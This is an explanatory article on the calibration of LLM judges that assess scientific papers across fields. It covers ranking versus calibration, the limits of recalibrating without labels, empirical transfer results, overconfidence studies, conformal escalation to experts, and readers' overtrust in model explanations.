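AUROC here is the chance that a random flawed paper scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counted as half. It is the same in both fields, so the scores are still useful for deciding which papers an expert reads first. But an editor who rejected every paper with a score of 80%, expecting to be wrong 20% of the time, would be wrong 69% of the time.

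Good ranking is therefore no evidence of good calibration. Replacing every 80% in the table with 51% and every 20% with 50% would leave the AUROC at 0.80. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove more generally that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged in every field.

### The same averages with reversed scores

Ranking can fail in a new field too, and average results may not reveal it. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge scores answers by how likely they are to be correct. Half of the answers get 0.25 and the other half get 0.75. With 200 answers in each of two fields, the results could be:

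| Score | Answers | Correct in field A | Correct in field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated in field A. In field B, every score is 50 points off, and higher-rated answers are more often wrong. Yet in each field, half of the answers are correct and the scores have the same distribution, so someone who compared only the averages would see no difference. A judge that favoured detailed answers could behave like this if detail indicated knowledge in field A and padding in field B.

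Averages can still reveal some failures. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are correct and $\mu$ is the judge's average score, then

$$\text{average calibration error} \ge |\pi - \mu|$$

If the judge's scores average 0.80 in a new field but only 55% of the answers are correct, the scores are off by at least 0.25 on average. If the average score matches the share of correct answers, the individual scores may still be badly wrong, as in field B.

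### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

A journal moving into a new field usually has many papers without expert verdicts, and its editors might hope to use them to recalibrate the judge. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee this will work without further assumptions.

Their proof compares two possible versions of the new field. All the papers look the same to the judge and get the same score. In one version a quarter of the papers are sound, and in the other three quarters are. The journal sees exactly the same information either way, namely its labelled papers from the old field and its unlabelled papers from the new one. Any method therefore has to give the same probability $q$ in both versions, and its errors are

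$$|q - 0.25| \quad \text{and} \quad |q - 0.75|$$

The errors in the two versions add up to at least 50 points, so at least one of them is 25 points or more. The safest choice is 50%, which is wrong by 25 points in both versions. Collecting a million more unlabelled papers wouldn't help.

Real papers differ from one another, but the difficulty remains because nothing in an unlabelled paper shows how often similar papers are sound. The proof covers only the worst case, so it does not show that calibration usually fails in a new field.

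The journal can rule out one of the two versions by making an assumption. It might assume that papers with the same content are equally likely to be sound in both fields, and give more weight to old papers that resemble the new ones. Or it might assume that only the base rate has changed, as in the first table, and estimate the new base rate from the scores. Either method works if its assumption is true, but the journal can't confirm the assumption from unlabelled papers.

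### Adjustments fitted on other data

Two common methods adjust a judge's probabilities with a simple formula. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T$, and Platt scaling has two, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{temperature: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{Platt: } \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. With $T = 2$, a score of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 50% stays at 50%. Platt scaling can also move all the scores up or down. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, 50% becomes 27%. Researchers choose the values of $T$, or of $a$ and $b$, that best fit a set of labelled cases.

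Afrin and Shihab tested whether such adjustments carry over to new data. Thirteen judges scored small language models' answers to 40 questions from each of eight public datasets, which covered school mathematics, code, exam questions, summaries and several kinds of factual question. For each answer, the judge saw a reference answer and rated correctness from 0 to 1.

In each transfer, the researchers fitted an adjustment to a judge's scores for 24 answers from one dataset and tested it on 24 answers from a second. The remaining 16 answers in the second dataset served as a small labelled sample. The main set contains 448 of the 1,176 transfers and covers each of eight small judges on all 56 ordered pairs of datasets.

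The measure is the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

| Adjustment | Fitted on | Transfers made worse | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.414 |
| Platt | one other dataset | 34% | 0.362 |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new dataset | 12% | 0.278 |
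| Temperature | one other dataset | 13% | 0.267 |
| Temperature | the seven other datasets | 17% | 0.251 |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new dataset | 9% | 0.243 |

Platt scaling fitted to the old dataset made 34% of the transfers worse, while temperature scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new dataset made only 9% worse. These two results differ in both method and labels. The new labels reduced the share made worse from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, and that smaller drop could easily be chance. An adjustment fitted to the new dataset is also the same whichever old dataset it is paired with, so the 9% comes from only 64 separate tests, and the adjustment did harm in 6 of them.

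Platt scaling probably works poorly on new datasets because its fit also depends on how common correct answers were in the old one. If nearly all the old answers were wrong, it lowers every score. In about a fifth of the fits, the formula gave every answer nearly the same probability, almost regardless of the judge's score.

Even after the best adjustment, temperature scaling with 16 new labels, the average Brier score was 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The unadjusted probabilities had scored much worse than 0.25, so moving them toward 50% was bound to help. The adjustment removed a lot of false confidence, but the adjusted probabilities contained almost no information about which answers were right.

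A confidence adjustment fitted on another dataset may harm better judges more. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 before adjustment (lower is better), and Platt scaling fitted on one dataset and applied to another worsened their scores in 55% of cases. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average from 0.232 to 0.284. Platt scaling with 16 new labels lowered Claude's average to 0.180 and did no harm in any of the eight datasets. Afrin and Shihab call the trend toward greater harm in better judges suggestive, which is fair because the study included only one frontier model.

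The two methods based on assumptions did no better. Giving more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones did harm in 34% of transfers, the same as ordinary Platt scaling. The datasets were so different that hardly any old questions resembled the new ones. Correcting for a changed base rate did harm in 49% of transfers. The difference between two datasets in the share of correct answers, which some people use as a warning sign, correlated only weakly with how badly Platt scaling did (0.25, with an interval that included zero). The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers.

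Better-calibrated scores can also lead to worse decisions if the cut-off stays the same. Afrin and Shihab calculated the average loss from a rule that accepts every answer scoring at least 0.5 and passes on the rest. Platt scaling fitted on other datasets raised this loss from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the cut-off. A journal that adjusts its judge's scores therefore has to set its cut-offs again.

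None of this directly measures transfer between scientific fields. A conversation summary and a piece of code differ in other ways than toxicology and pharmacology do, and may well differ more. Most of the judges were small models, each test used only 24 answers, and no person labelled any of them. In the summary dataset, a small language model decided most of the labels. These details affect the percentages but not the impossibility proof, so a journal using a current model would probably get different percentages.

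### How overconfident judges are

Many judges are too confident even on familiar test questions. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to judge the 350 pairs of answers in JudgeBench and state their confidence in each verdict. The gap in the table is the difference between stated confidence and accuracy within each group of verdicts given with similar confidence, averaged across the groups.

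| Judge | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 points |

The more accurate judges in the table were also better calibrated, but the reported gaps between confidence and accuracy may be too large. Four of the 14 judges had accuracies well below 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. This suggests that the scoring required more than one correct choice, such as choosing the correct answer in both presentation orders. If so, the study compared the judges' confidence in a single verdict with their accuracy under a stricter scoring rule.

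Newer models can do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. Some answers were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed every time and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

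Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, where lower is better. The one person who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. These results cover only a model's confidence in its own answers, and a model that is well calibrated about those could still be overconfident about other people's papers.

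Task difficulty seems to affect whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A journal therefore can't correct its judge's confidence by subtracting 10 points in every field. If the new field is harder for the judge than the old one, the judge will probably be more overconfident there.

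Stated confidence is also less useful when a question has several good answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote different versions of 539 questions, including one with a single correct answer and one that accepted any of several. They measured how well 16 kinds of confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is the best possible and 0 is random. The model's stated confidence scored 0.611 with a single correct answer, the second-best result, but 0.262 with several, the worst. Judging a paper's importance or design is often closer to a question with several correct answers, because experts can reasonably disagree.

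A strong recent model can still be confidently wrong in a specialist field. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to choose the right legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) from several options or decline to choose. When none of the options was correct, the model picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. According to the paper, ignoring picks with confidence below 90% reduced the mistakes, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled cases.

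### Passing uncertain cases to an expert

A journal with labelled cases can choose such a threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge give a verdict only if its confidence is at least $\lambda$. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger and more expensive judge, and if none is confident enough, the case gets no automatic verdict. The guarantee is that

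$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreements that the user will accept. The guarantee itself can fail with a small probability, $\delta$, because the cases used to choose $\lambda$ might be unrepresentative by chance.

To find $\lambda$, Jung and colleagues start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they count how often the judge disagrees with people and calculate an upper limit for the true rate. They stop before the limit exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose a journal has 500 labelled cases, accepts 10% disagreement and sets $\delta$ at 10%:

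| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 8.8% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 27 (9%) | 11.5% |

The journal would stop at 0.9 because at 0.8 the true rate could be too high, even though the observed 9% is within the tolerance. In a test on Chatbot Arena votes with a target of 85% agreement, a method that ran GPT-4 and used only the observed rate met the target in 54% of 1,000 runs. The method of Jung and colleagues, which allows for chance, met it in 91% of runs and gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with the voters on only about 78%.

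The quality of the confidence scores affects how many cases the judge can handle. GPT-4's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, so Jung and colleagues showed the judge a few choices made by each of five human annotators, had it predict how each would choose on a new pair of responses, and averaged the predictions. This cut its calibration error on one chat benchmark from 0.215 to 0.095.

Even perfect confidence scores can't avoid passing on some cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives the minimum share. If the judge is wrong in a share $\mu$ of all cases and the tolerance is $\alpha$, the judge has to pass on at least

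$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time needs to pass on at least 16% of cases to reach a 5% error rate. In a new field where it is wrong 40% of the time, it needs to pass on at least 37%. A judge that is just as confident in the new field will pass on far too few.

#### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The upper limit of 8.8% in the example comes from counting disagreements on the journal's 500 labelled cases. If those cases were in pharmacology, the limit doesn't apply to disagreements in toxicology.

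A method may still meet its target where its guarantee no longer applies. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of distribution shift by choosing thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried. But the questions and voters were of the same kind as before, so this was a much smaller change than a move to a new scientific field.

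Larger changes can break the method. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports tests of a similar technique on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. When the researchers applied the threshold from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These tasks didn't involve judging, but the guarantee depends on the same condition.

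Later methods for judges have the same weakness. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and passes the case on only if it is still uncertain. The evidence may help in an unfamiliar field, but the threshold still comes from labelled cases of the old kind. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee can break under distribution shift, and suggests monitoring for drift and recalibrating. Other methods allow for some kinds of shift, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) notes, but the impossibility proof implies that each needs either new labels or an assumption about how the new cases differ.

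One expert's opinion doesn't always settle a case that a model passes on. When several people judged the same pairs of chat answers, an average of 90% chose the majority's answer on pairs that the model judges decided, compared with 82% on pairs that the models left to a person. Experts are therefore more likely to disagree about the cases that reach them, and a journal may need two or three opinions on these.

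### Readers who trust the explanation

Most readers of an AI review never see a probability, so they judge the model's confidence from what it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 people read multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, each with a model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

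The participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their judgments were also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal probabilities. In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But the choice of questions can't explain the effect of length. That effect is more worrying for a journal because AI reviews often include long technical arguments.

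Readers' estimates became more accurate when explanations were reworded to begin with a phrase that matched the model's internal confidence, such as a statement of uncertainty when that confidence was low. But this only passes on the model's confidence, so a judge that is overconfident in toxicology will make the editor overconfident too.

Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects of the exam questions. An expert might do better in her own field, but an editor who uses a model as a judge because no expert is available is in much the same position as the participants.

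### Judging outside one's field

People also give confident verdicts in fields they don't know. In the 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as people who can judge well in one field but pass judgment in another, where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment.

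Missing skills may be the greater problem for LLM judges. GPT-5.2 criticised the particle physics paper for omissions that are normal in that field. It had the relevant fact but misjudged its importance, as a capable scientist from another field might.

People working outside their field usually get some warning, because the vocabulary is unfamiliar, the reading is slow, and colleagues may ask about their qualifications. They often ignore these signs, but a language model may not get them at all. Its training text includes something from nearly every field, so it can write fluently about toxicology whether or not it can assess a toxicology paper. It also has no degree or publication list to show an editor where its expertise ends.

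Low confidence could serve as a warning sign instead, but GPT-6 Luna's 91% confidence in wrong legal answers shows that a model can be confident even when it is wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared the confidence and performance of 20 models on six benchmarks. If the stronger claim in its title is right, a model's confidence may reflect how hard a question looks in general and be a poor guide to whether that particular model can answer it.

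Editors may also extend their trust too far. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about what a model can do. People may assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar is also good at constructing sentences, and they make the same kind of inference about language models. An editor who has seen a judge find subtle errors in chemistry papers could easily assume that it will also find them in toxicology papers.

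A journal can supply one of the missing warning signs by training a simple program to recognise papers unlike those used to validate the judge. The journal could then send those papers to an expert, however confident the judge is. In the experiment by Afrin and Shihab, a similar program that looked only at words and pairs of words could tell the questions in one dataset from those in another almost perfectly. The journal's program would miss some unfamiliar papers, because neighbouring subfields are harder to tell apart than mathematics and code. It would also send the expert some papers that the judge could have assessed correctly, since a paper can use unfamiliar words to discuss a familiar problem.
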